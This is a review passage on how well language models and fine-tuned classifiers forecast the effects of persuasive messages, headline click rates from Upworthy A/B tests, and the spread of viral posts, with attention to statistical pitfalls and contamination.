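Field experiments, which record what people do in everyday life, are even harder to predict. Besides forecasting how a message affects those who read it, the model has to forecast whether people will notice it and whether anything will stop them from acting on it. For example, a model could not have predicted from the script of UCLA's vaccine video how few patients would watch it.

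*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* shows how models can go wrong about behaviour. It used an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries that compared 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate, such as reporting the scientific consensus or asking people to write a letter to future generations. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees, from zero to eight, that participants earned through a work task. Three small language models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, then simulated the participants.

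On average, the models' forecasts missed the real effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Two simple statistical models missed by 4.3 to 4.4 points, but they had learned from people's real answers in the experiment. The language models' errors were largest for tree planting.

This seems to be partly because the models overestimated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and planting trees was just 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers rewrote a message to reverse its argument, the model's forecasts for attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but those for tree planting followed no consistent pattern. When the model was told that behaviour changes less than attitudes, its forecast improved for one message, barely changed for another and became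 much worse for a third.

The choice of prompt also made a large difference. Showing the models real answers from six similar people made the simulated answers more lifelike, but it made the forecasts of effects worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on tree planting rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt had the models reason from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. It improved the forecasts in eight of the nine combinations and reduced the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. A user who chose the prompt with the most lifelike answers would therefore have got worse forecasts. The models tested were inexpensive and lightweight, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about the best current systems.

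GPT-4's record on published field experiments looks better. *The AI interviewer* reports that Chen and colleagues used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics, and about 78% of the predictions were right. *Simulating Public Opinion* adds that performance was very uneven, and worse for studies on gender or outside Western countries. The 78% is also hard to interpret, partly because predicting a study's conclusion is easier than predicting the size of an effect or the best of several messages. A forecaster who always expected the researchers' idea to work might also do well, because journals prefer to publish positive findings. And since the experiments were already published, some of their results may have been in the training data.

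### Who will respond differently

Campaigns often want to know who a message will work on. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4's forecasts were broadly accurate across demographic groups, although Bickley notes some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. But a model can be accurate within every group and still fail to predict which group a message will influence most.

In this invented example, a model makes the same forecasts for women and men:

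| Message | Effect on women | Effect on men | Forecast for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

The forecasts have a correlation of about 0.99 with the effects on both women and men, because the messages that work well on one group also work well on the other. But the forecasts don't show that B works better on women and the other two work better on men. Real audiences can differ in this way, as the booster texts showed.

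Models seem to be much worse at forecasting such differences than at forecasting average effects. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated the participants of 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects (the average effects of a treatment) but only 47% of the interactions (effects that depend on something else, such as the reader's politics or another feature of the situation).

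Part of the gap may come from the experiments, which measure interactions less precisely than overall effects. With two groups of equal size, the difference between their effects has twice the margin of error of the overall effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many participants. Some published interactions were probably flukes that no forecaster should be expected to reproduce. Because interactions are harder to measure, a campaign needs a much bigger trial to check a model's advice about whom to target than to check which message is best.

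### Do newer models do better?

Three studies from the autumn of 2026 tested much newer models than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but none had a model rank a large set of messages written for the same purpose. Their results on effect sizes seem to conflict, largely because the studies obtained and measured the forecasts in different ways.

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 experiments from psychology and management journals, in which participants typically read a scenario and answered questions about it. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The models predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 79–83% of 42 comparisons. For the 25 effects whose size the researchers could compare, the correlation between simulated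 and human effect sizes ranged from 0.54 to 0.70.

The models greatly exaggerated the sizes of the effects. Ye and colleagues measured effect sizes with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two conditions' average answers by the standard deviation of the answers within the conditions. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The average error was 0.8 for the Qwen model and between 1.3 and 3.9 for the other three.

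The researchers attribute most of this exaggeration to the simulated participants being too alike. If a message raises the average rating on a seven-point scale from 4.0 to 4.5, and people's ratings have an SD of 1.25, *d* is 0.4. If a model forecasts the same half-point rise but its simulated people have an SD of only 0.25, *d* is 2.0, which is five times too large even though the forecast is exactly right in rating points. In one experiment, the three larger models gave identical answers throughout a pair of conditions, so the SD was zero and *d* could not be calculated.

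A user can avoid this error by reading the forecast in points or dividing it by the standard deviation from an earlier survey of real people. The lack of variety also makes significance tests on simulated data almost worthless. The four models correctly identified only 2 to 5 of the comparisons in which the human experiment found no significant effect.

Ye and colleagues then trained the Qwen model further, on data that included 63 other experiments, and called the result Chiron. Kolluri and colleagues had already found that training on past experiments makes simulated answers more realistic, but Ye and colleagues tested predictions of the effects themselves. Chiron's average error in *d* was 0.22, its correlation with the real effects was 0.87, and it got the direction right in 90% of comparisons. It also correctly identified 14 of the comparisons with no significant effect. These are large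 improvements, though the sizes come from only eight studies. An error of 0.22 is also still about as big as a conventionally small effect, and most persuasive messages have small effects at best.

Shao and colleagues found the opposite problem in an experiment closer to everyday persuasion. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, simulate two studies of messages about climate norms. In one, 4,003 Americans were told that 79% of their fellow Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. In the other, 3,361 people in 11 countries were told the equivalent figure for their own country. For each simulated person, the model was given the real participant's answers from before the message.

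The simulated effects on people's intentions to speak up about the climate were close to the real ones on three of the four measures, but the real effects were so small that always predicting zero would have been close on all four. Beliefs about what other people think were a better test because the messages changed them. Real participants' beliefs moved by 0.351 SD, while the beliefs Sonnet simulated moved by 0.065 SD, less than a fifth as much. Sonnet's predictions may have stayed too close to the answers people gave before they saw the message. Sonnet did correctly predict that the message would have a larger effect on people who had underestimated the norm more. It made its errors even though it recognised the American study every time the researchers asked about it, so a model can recognise an experiment and still simulate it inaccurately.

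The best results so far come from asking a model to predict a study's effects directly instead of having it simulate people. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the study plans that researchers had registered and asked what effects the researchers would find. One question was how a set of pricing schemes would change the chance that a shop visitor buys something. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials, but they tested economic policies and programmes more often than messages.

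Vivalt's precautions against contamination are unusually strict. She used only studies whose results first appeared after a model's training data ended, and the models had no internet access. When asked to report any results they recalled, the models reported none from the studies she kept, but some from studies she had excluded because their findings had leaked early. She also removed each model's most accurate forecasts, up to about half of the papers, in case the model had seen those results without reporting it. The models still beat a simple benchmark on the rest.

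This table gives the average squared error (lower is better), in squared standard deviations, on 862 questions from 21 papers whose results came out in May 2026 or later.

| Forecaster | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
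| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

Without any rescaling, GPT-6 Astra's error was 47% lower than the zero rule's. Some of the remaining error came from chance in the trials themselves. On the 538 questions for which Vivalt could subtract this chance error, Astra's error was 62% lower than the zero rule's. The other models' errors differed much less from each other than from GPT-5.1's, so a user probably gains little by switching between recent models.

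Astra's forecasts exaggerated effects only slightly. When Vivalt plotted real effects against the forecasts, the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.86, so a forecast that was 10 points higher went with a real effect that was 8.6 points higher on average. For GPT-4 in the working paper, the slope was 0.56. The improvement could be due to the newer model, to asking for the result directly, or to the different kind of experiment. In any case, a correction factor applies only to the model and method it was calculated from. Applying GPT-4's factor to Astra's forecasts would turn a mild overestimate into an underestimate of about a third.

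Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time for every model except GPT-5.1, whose ranges were too narrow. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so they can help a writer decide which drafts most need a real test. Forecasts also tended to be better for studies with longer descriptions, although that relationship varied, and those studies may have been more predictable anyway.

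Even these errors are large next to the effects of many messages. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, or about 2.7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. That is larger than the average effect of a campaign advertisement in the 2018 and 2020 tests. Astra's errors might be smaller for advertisements than for economic programmes, since the effects of advertisements vary less, but they would have to be much smaller for Astra to tell a good advertisement from an average one.

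## Can models predict which headline people will click?

Websites record clicks automatically, and many routinely test several versions of a headline. One publisher can therefore supply tens of thousands of experiments, enough to train a forecasting model as well as test one. Clicks also measure actual behaviour, but a click shows only that a headline drew someone in. The reader may have disliked the article or never finished it.

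### Upworthy's headline tests

Much of the research on headlines uses tests run by Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 and known for teasing headlines. *When curiosity gaps backfire* reports that, in an early example, the founders retitled the video "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" as "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and it attracted 17 million views.

Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for each article, sometimes with different images. The site then ran an A/B test, showing each visitor one version at random and counting the clicks. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released 32,487 of these tests, run from January 2013 to April 2015, in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. On average, about 3,600 visitors saw each version and 54 of them clicked, a click rate of 1.5%. In one test for a story about fracking in New York, a headline about the state's water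 supply got 15 clicks from 2,675 views, while one that presented Yoko Ono as the last obstacle to fracking got 34 from 2,734.

Part of the archive is unreliable. An outside researcher noticed that some tests had shown certain headlines more often than others, which is unlikely under random assignment. In their *Author Correction* (2024), Matias, Munger and colleagues trace the problem to 7,004 tests, 22% of the total, from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014. They suspect the cache, which stored finished copies of a page to cope with heavy traffic. It probably served every visitor a copy with one headline until that copy expired, then a copy with another. Upworthy's visitors changed with whatever story was popular that day, so a headline in these tests may have won because of who was visiting at the time. Seven teams that had already published research on cause and effect using the archive repeated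 their analyses without the suspect tests, and Matias (2024) reports that none of their findings changed materially.

The remaining tests have a milder flaw. Editors watched the clicks come in and stopped a test when they were satisfied, which tends to exaggerate the winner's lead because they may stop during a lucky streak.

People find it hard to pick which headline will get more clicks. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) showed undergraduates pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click rates and asked which was more attractive. The students chose the headline with the higher click rate 45% of the time in a survey of 202 and 52% of the time in a survey of 339, and neither result is distinguishable from guessing. They were asked for their own taste, about a decade after the headlines were tested, so a forecaster should be able to do better.

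### Asking a model or training it on clicks

Jung and An compared two ways of using a language model: asking it what readers would click, and fine-tuning it on what they did click. They left out the faulty months, trained on tests created before October 2014 and evaluated on later ones. From each later test, they took the two headlines whose click rates differed most clearly, provided the difference was statistically significant and the headlines shared an image and opening paragraph. This gave 2,892 pairs.

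Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was first asked which headline it would click while scrolling through social media. Its pair accuracy was 53.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, scored 72.1% when asked which headline had the higher click rate.

Jung and An then fine-tuned the small model by showing it the headlines tested on an article and training it to match each headline's share of the clicks, much as Suh and colleagues had trained models to match poll answers. Its accuracy rose to 86.5%. The training took 43 minutes on a single Apple computer.

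One pair of headlines introduced an article about superheroes and mental illness. "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had a click rate of 0.27%, while "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had 1.20%. The untrained small model and Opus both picked the Batman headline, and the fine-tuned model picked the one with the higher click rate. Jung and An chose this pair because only the fine-tuned model got it right, so it isn't typical.

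| Forecaster | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% |
| Simple classifier trained on words and word pairs | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on sentence embeddings | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on clicks | 86.5% |

The 53.7% is a weak baseline because this version of Qwen had never been trained to follow instructions. The comparison with Opus is more informative. A classifier that looks only at which words and word pairs appear came within 3 points of Opus, and a fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters beat Opus by 11 points.

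Unlike Opus, though, the fine-tuned models had been trained on data from Upworthy's own audience. To narrow this advantage, Jung and An gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the ten most similar pairs from the training data, with the winners marked. Its accuracy rose from 62.8% to 71.2%, still far below that of the fine-tuned models. More reasoning didn't close the gap either. On a subset of 600 pairs, Opus scored 70.2% with one quick answer and 73.7% with longer reasoning and a majority vote over five answers.

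Fine-tuning needs a lot of past tests. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.8% when trained on a quarter of the data, about 1,900 sets of headlines. A publisher with that many tests could still expect to do better by training a small model than by asking Opus, at least on pairs like these, but most organisations have far fewer.

Upworthy published only the winning headlines, so a model might have seen them before. To check, Jung and An gave the untrained small model the first half of each of 600 headlines. It completed only one exactly, and it recalled winners no better than losers. They did not run this check on Opus, but any memory of the winners would have helped Opus, so it can't explain why Opus did worse.

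### Clear winners are easier to pick

The 86.5% figure applies only to pairs with a clear winner, and a third of the later tests had no such pair. Among the pairs that qualified, Opus picked the winner in 67.3% of the third with the smallest gaps in click rate and 77.5% of the third with the largest.

Leaving out close pairs is reasonable because their recorded winner is often wrong. Suppose two headlines have true click rates of 1.0% and 1.1%, and 3,000 people see each. Chance will put the worse one ahead about 35% of the time, so a perfect forecaster would appear to be right only about 65% of the time. But an editor with two new headlines doesn't know whether the pair is close, and so should expect an accuracy below 86.5%.

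Editors also usually have more than two headlines to choose from. On whole tests, which averaged just over four headlines, the same fine-tuned model picked the most-clicked one 46.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing. Some of its misses would matter little, because its choice may have been nearly as good as the winner, or the winner may have come first by chance.

Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng got a similar accuracy of 46.9% by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, and 46.3% with a simple regression on embeddings. Prompting GPT-4 gave 38–40%. The researchers say random guessing would get 33%, but the numbers of headlines in their tests imply about 25%, which would make all these results better relative to chance. GPT-4 did about equally well whether the examples in its prompt named the right winners or the wrong ones. This suggests that it learned the format of the task from the examples, but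 little about what readers like.

### Separating the headline from the article

A headline's click rate depends partly on its article. A model that ignores this may learn which subjects are popular, but an editor needs to know which wording is best.

Jung and An deal with this in a second way of fine-tuning, in which the model reads one headline at a time and gives probabilities for "click" and "skip". Its score for headline *h*, written ℓ(*h*), is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. The forecast click rate for headline *j* of article *i* is

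$$r_{ij} = \sigma\left(\alpha_i + \ell(h_{ij})\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *α* with subscript *i* is the article's own appeal, the same for all its headlines, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

A story about a film star might get a click rate of 3.0% with a dull headline and 3.6% with a good one, while a story about water policy gets 0.5% and 1.0%. Without *α*, the model would have to score the dull film-star headline far above the good water headline, so it would learn to give higher scores to headlines about film stars. With an *α* for each story, it only has to fit the difference between headlines for the same story. On the scale of ℓ, that difference is 0.19 for the film star and 0.70 for water policy, so the model learns more from the water story, where wording mattered more. For the two superhero headlines, the difference is 1.50.

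Training adjusts the model to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. If headline *j* got *c* clicks from *n* views, the quantity to maximise is the binomial log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left[c_{ij}\log r_{ij} + (n_{ij}-c_{ij})\log(1-r_{ij})\right]$$

Each click adds the logarithm of the forecast click rate to the score, and each view without a click adds the logarithm of the forecast rate of not clicking. A headline with 30 clicks from 3,000 views therefore counts ten times as much as one with 3 clicks from 300 views, although both have a click rate of 1%.

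This method scored 87.4% on the pairs, too close to 86.5% for the difference to mean much. Similar scores are expected because the two training methods are mathematically almost the same when click rates are near 1%. Jung and An also tried giving every article the same *α*. Accuracy collapsed, but training had not converged, so we can't tell from that run how much separate *α* terms improve accuracy.

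When an editor compares two headlines for the same new article, *α* cancels out, so Jung and An's model can help choose between them. Predicting how many clicks to expect requires *α*, which can't be calculated from the headline score. To forecast click rates in the later tests, Jung and An had to set *α* from the total clicks each article actually got, so their model can't forecast a new article's traffic.

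### Too fond of questions

The losing Batman headline ends with a question, and questions generally did badly at Upworthy. Across the 2,892 pairs, question marks had a correlation of −0.174 with winning. Before fine-tuning, the small model's choices had a correlation of +0.075 with question marks, and the correlation remained positive when Jung and An asked which headline had got more clicks instead of which one it would click. After fine-tuning on clicks, the same model given the same prompt had a correlation of −0.165, close to the one for actual winners.

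Opus did tend to choose headlines without questions, but the correlation was only −0.072. That could reflect its lower accuracy, since a model with 72.1% accuracy would show a correlation of about −0.077 if its mistakes were unrelated to question marks. Opus did underestimate the penalty in Jung and An's preferred test, which compares it with a text classifier made equally inaccurate. The evidence of a bias is therefore much stronger for the small model.

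Nobody has shown where the bias comes from. One guess is that models learned it from the common advice that questions engage readers, and that their training text seldom records people scrolling past a question.

### News clicks and watch time

Fine-tuning helped less when the outcome depended more on the reader. Jung and An used records from Microsoft News that list the headlines each person saw and the one they clicked. Random guessing would be right 21.8% of the time. On 1,000 of these lists, the fine-tuned Qwen model picked the clicked headline 31.0% of the time and Sonnet 28.7%. Adding up to ten headlines the person had clicked before raised their scores to 40.2% and 38.1%. On 3,000 new lists with the same kind of click history, Sonnet was slightly ahead, 38.6% to 38.1%.

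Each headline here belonged to a different article, so the model mostly had to work out what a particular person wanted to read about. Any capable model can infer that from a few past clicks, but an editor rewording one headline for everyone has no such clue.

Jung and An also tried to forecast watch time on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The model was given the captions of two videos shown to the same person on the same day and had to pick the one that person watched for longer than about 18 seconds or to the end. The fine-tuned model was right 56.2% of the time on 3,000 pairs. On the 1,000 pairs also given to Sonnet, it scored 55.9% to Sonnet's 53.5%, which is not a reliable difference. Adding a viewing history raised Sonnet's score to 59.4% but barely changed the fine-tuned model's, perhaps because it was never trained to use one. Captions leave out most of what keeps someone watching.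 Fine-tuning had a clearer advantage in predicting likes on short videos, especially when the model was also given descriptions of the frames.

### Ten personas against one reader

Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, tested a panel of personas against a generic-reader prompt on Upworthy headlines.

The panel had ten invented members, each with an age, a sex, a preferred platform and a few habits. One was a 68-year-old retiree who likes heartwarming stories and avoids headlines that feel like tricks. The generic prompt described only "a typical U.S. social-media news reader in 2014". Both the panel prompts and the generic prompt asked for the likelihood of clicking, from 0 to 1. Each headline got thirty scores from the panel, three per member, and thirty from the generic prompt, so neither method had the advantage of averaging more scores.

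On 188 tests with a clear winner, the generic reader did much better:

| Model | Persona panel picked the winner | Generic reader picked the winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% | 54.8% |

Some of these tests came from the faulty months. Without those tests, the generic reader's lead in picking the best headline was 22 points with GPT-4.1 and 11 with Gemini. With Gemini, it was no longer clearly better at ranking all the headlines. In an earlier analysis of about 400 tests, Maiorano combined the personas' scores in six ways, including medians and simulated elections, and none did as well as the generic reader.

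The study doesn't establish why the panel did worse. The persona descriptions may be part of the reason, because a persona's invented tastes can outweigh what the model has learned about which headlines work. Five of the ten panel members are described as disliking clickbait, hype or overused viral formats, while Upworthy's visitors had come to a site famous for them.

Personas drawn from real clicks may do better. Jung and An had Sonnet write eight personas from groups of headline pairs with the winners marked, then fitted each persona's weight to past clicks, as in the persona mixtures of Bui and colleagues. Together, the personas scored 71.0% on the 600-pair subset, about the same as Opus with no persona. But each persona's prompt also included solved examples, which may be the main reason for the score.

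Maiorano found the opposite on Reddit, where users had posted the same image under different titles. The panel picked the best title 40.3% of the time and the generic reader 30.2%. But the study judged titles by the share of votes that were upvotes, which also depends on when a post appeared and who saw it. When a model gave several titles the same top score, the analysis counted the first one listed as its pick. Both methods' overall rankings were almost unrelated to the votes, so the panel's lead is weak evidence that personas help.

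The Upworthy result is also limited because it comes from one panel, which was not weighted to match Upworthy's audience, and from tests selected for having clear winners. The prompts described someone on social media, but the archive recorded clicks on Upworthy's own site. Maiorano, who has a commercial interest in tools that simulate readers, concludes only that such a panel should have to beat a generic reader before anyone relies on it, which is an inexpensive check.

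### Giving a live test a head start

A forecast that is right less than half the time can still improve a live test. An ordinary A/B test divides visitors equally among the headlines until it ends, so it keeps showing the bad ones. An adaptive test shifts visitors towards whichever headline is doing well, but it starts with no data on any of them. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng built LOLA, a system that starts an adaptive test from a language model's forecasts (*Marketing Science*, 2025).

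LOLA treats each forecast as though it came from earlier visitors. If the model forecasts a click rate of 2%, and the forecast counts as 1,000 views, the headline starts with 20 imaginary clicks. For each new visitor, LOLA calculates two optimistic estimates for every headline:

$$U_1 = \frac{c}{n} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}, \qquad U_2 = \frac{c + m\hat p}{n+m} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n+m}}$$

Here *c* and *n* are the headline's real clicks and views, *t* is the total views for all headlines so far, *p̂* is the forecast click rate and *m* is the number of imaginary views. The square-root terms are a bonus for uncertainty, which gives rarely shown headlines another chance, and *b* sets its size. LOLA takes the smaller of the two estimates for each headline and shows the visitor the headline with the highest result.

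Suppose the headline with the 2% forecast has received 500 of the first 1,000 views and 5 clicks. With the researchers' settings (*m* = 1,000 and *b* = 0.08), *U*₁ is 1.94% and *U*₂ is 2.21%, so LOLA uses 1.94%. Using the smaller number keeps LOLA from showing a bad headline for long just because its forecast was too high.

The researchers chose 1,000 imaginary views because that number worked best on past tests. This suggests the forecast was roughly as informative as 1,000 real views, less than a third of the 3,600 that Upworthy typically gave each headline.

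They then simulated visitors who clicked at the rates recorded in the archive. This table shows how many more clicks LOLA got than each alternative:

| Alternative | 50 views per headline | 1,000 views per headline |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test, then the winner | 8.7% | 5.1% |
| Adaptive test without forecasts | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Forecast only, no test | 0.1% | 5.0% |

With very little traffic, nearly all the gain came from the forecast rather than from testing. With more traffic, real clicks corrected the forecast's mistakes, and its advantage over an adaptive test without forecasts began to shrink. A small newsletter would therefore gain more from forecasts than a site as busy as Upworthy. These results come from simulations on old data, so a live trial could turn out differently, particularly if readers' tastes have changed.

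### Simulating the whole test

Some researchers simulate the visitors. *AgentA/B* (2025) creates agents with personas and shopping goals, assigns each to one of two working versions of a website and records what they do. Each agent repeatedly reads the page, decides on an action and carries it out. This method can test layouts and menus as well as wording, but it depends on the agents reacting as real visitors would.

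In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) checked a simpler simulation against 67 past marketing tests on a large shopping site. For each test, they created 1,000 agents, each based on the profile of a customer who had taken part. A general-purpose language model predicted whether each agent would click on each version tested, such as a banner offering free shipping or a members' discount.

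The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70% of tests, but always predicting that the new version would win would have been right in 57%, and the simulation itself tended to predict wins. Chance also affected the real results so much that repeating a test would have given the same direction only 69% of the time. Even a forecaster who always knew the true direction would have matched at most about 81% of the recorded results. Hut and Masoero conclude that, with only 67 tests, the 70% is not clear evidence that the simulation could tell good versions from bad ones. When they sorted the results into launch, reject or undecided, the simulation agreed with the real test 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

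It also greatly exaggerated the effects, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect. To correct for this, Hut and Masoero first simulated how customers had behaved before each test, which was already known. The simulated customers were more active than the real ones, so Hut and Masoero fitted a formula to match the simulated behaviour to the real behaviour, then applied it to the forecasts for the test.

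The correction cut the squared error by a factor of about 77 on 16 tests, after allowing for chance in the real results. Much of that improvement may come from shrinking large forecasts towards the small effects that marketing tests usually find. Hut and Masoero don't report how well a forecast of zero effect would have done, so it is unclear whether the corrected simulation would beat it.

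## Can models predict what will go viral?

A post goes viral when its readers share it, the people they reach share it in turn, and it ends up with a far larger audience than most posts get. Researchers call this chain of shares a cascade.

"Viral" can describe a cascade's size or its shape. A film star with 50 million followers can reach a huge audience in one step, while a rumour may reach as many people through thousands of small steps. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) measures shape by the average number of steps between any two people in the cascade. If 100 people all share a post directly from its author, the average is just under 2. If the same 101 people form a single chain, it is 34. Most forecasts are about size, and researchers usually call a post viral if its size passes a cutoff, such as the top 10% of its community.

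How widely a post spreads depends mainly on its content, on who sends it and when, and on chance. The sender and timing determine who sees the post first, and chance has large effects because people copy one another. A language model that sees only the draft has direct information only about the content.

### One song, eight outcomes

Nobody can rerun a social network to see whether the same post would succeed twice, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran an equivalent test with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, often known as the Music Lab experiment. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded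 each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight copies of the site, or "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

Showing the counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. It also made a song's success vary more from one world to another. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. Some of that increase may have come from people trying the songs at the top of the list.

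Quality still affected how well a song did. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by how often people downloaded a song when they could not see how many others had. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

This limits what audience simulation can do. Simulating readers who each react to a draft alone can forecast what happened among the visitors who saw no counts, but even a perfect simulation would not predict which of the eight worlds a song would end up in.

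A simple model shows how copying produces this uncertainty. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new visitor picks each song with probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After many visitors, either song's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. One song will usually end up well ahead, and people will be tempted to attribute its success to its quality.

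False information about popularity can have the same effect. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' displayed popularity. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

### Forecasting before anyone has shared

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to forecast how many retweets a tweet would get, using only information available when it was posted. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015, each linking to one of 100 popular English-language sites. Fewer than 3% of the cascades (a tweet and its retweets) involved ten or more retweeters.

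They scored their forecasts with *R²*, the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - s_i)^2}{\sum_i (\bar{s} - s_i)^2}$$

Here *sᵢ* is the size of cascade *i*, *f* is the forecast and *s̄* is the average size. Always forecasting the average scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1.

Predictions based on a tweet's content scored well below 0.05, even when they used the number of retweets that earlier tweets of the same link had received. Predictions based on basic facts about the author, such as follower count, scored nearly 0.2. Adding the author's average number of retweets on past tweets raised the score to 0.42, or 0.48 on the tweets with the most complete data. Predictions based on that average alone scored almost as well as those based on all the other information combined.

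Content may predict more than its low score suggests. Martin and colleagues described a tweet by features such as the linked site, its subject and the topic of the page's title, but not by its wording. A language model that reads the tweet has more information. The author's record may also reflect good writing, not only a large following, so it could include some of the effect of content.

To find out how much forecasts could improve, the researchers simulated cascades on an artificial network of 7 million accounts. Each piece of content had a reproduction number, the average number of additional people each sharer prompted to share it. When all content had the same reproduction number and the forecaster knew everything except chance events, the best possible *R²* was about 0.93. When the reproduction number averaged 0.20 and varied by 15% between pieces of content, the best possible *R²*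 fell to 0.60. This is probably because a few pieces then spread much more easily, and their cascades are larger and more erratic.

Imperfect knowledge of the content's appeal lowers the score further. If 100 people share a post directly from its author and each sharer leads to *R* further shares on average, the expected total is

$$100\,(1 + R + R^2 + \dots) = \frac{100}{1-R}$$

for any *R* below 1. With *R* at 0.90 the total is 1,000, and with *R* at 0.95 it is 2,000. A forecaster who misjudges the appeal of a contagious post by about 5% can therefore be wrong about its reach by a factor of two.

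The exact ceilings depend on a highly simplified network and on *R²*, which squares the errors, so a few enormous cascades can dominate the score. A forecaster could score poorly and still rank ordinary posts fairly well.

### Forecasting after the first shares

Forecasts improve greatly once people have started resharing a post. Cheng and colleagues studied 150,572 photos posted on Facebook in June 2013 and reshared at least five times. They used only data from up to the fifth reshare to forecast whether each photo would reach ten reshares.

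They chose ten because it makes guessing right half the time. Cascade sizes roughly follow a power law, under which the chance that a cascade of at least *k* reshares goes on to reach *s* is

$$P(\text{size} \ge s \mid \text{size} \ge k) = \left(\frac{k}{s}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

On Facebook α was about 2, so about half of all cascades that reach any given size go on to double.

| Information used | Accuracy |
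|---|---|
| Content of the photo and caption | 55.8% |
| Original poster | 63.7% |
| Shape of the cascade so far | 67.1% |
| People who reshared it | 73.0% |
| Timing of views and reshares | 78.0% |
| Everything | 79.5% |

Timing alone predicted nearly as well as all the factors combined. In the two-song model, too, the winner is unpredictable at the start but soon becomes much more predictable. Once one song leads by 8 downloads to 2, it has a 98% chance of staying ahead in the long run, even though the songs are equally good.

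Facebook also had 983 groups of identical photos that different people uploaded. Within a group, a few copies typically got most of the reshares. Cheng and colleagues could pick the most successful of ten copies from their early reshares 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Because the copies were identical, the forecast must have relied on who posted them, when, and how the resharing began.

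Such a forecast can help a publisher decide which post to promote, but it is little help to someone writing a post. As Martin and colleagues point out, it amounts to predicting that a post will succeed tomorrow because it is succeeding today.

### Same sender, different words

Writers control the wording of their messages. To isolate its effect, Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, collected pairs of tweets in which the same person shared the same link in different words. They kept pairs posted within 12 hours of each other by people with more than 5,000 followers. They then dropped the half with the most similar wording and kept only the remaining pairs with the largest gaps in retweets. This left 11,404 pairs, and they collected another 1,770 for a final test.

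Some authors had posted the identical text twice. Under the same limits on time and followers, the retweet counts for the two posts had a correlation of 0.85, so chance and timing had not overwhelmed other factors.

When people were asked which of two tweets others would be more likely to retweet, they were right 61.3% of the time on average. A majority vote of 39 people per pair got 73% right, though on only 100 pairs. A simple classifier, trained on the tweets' words and on features such as length, got 65.6% right in the final test. Tweets did better when they asked readers to retweet, included more information, resembled a news headline or used language typical of Twitter. Tweet writers' instincts were only partly right. In their second attempts, they tended to mention other users and address the reader as "you" more often, but neither helped.

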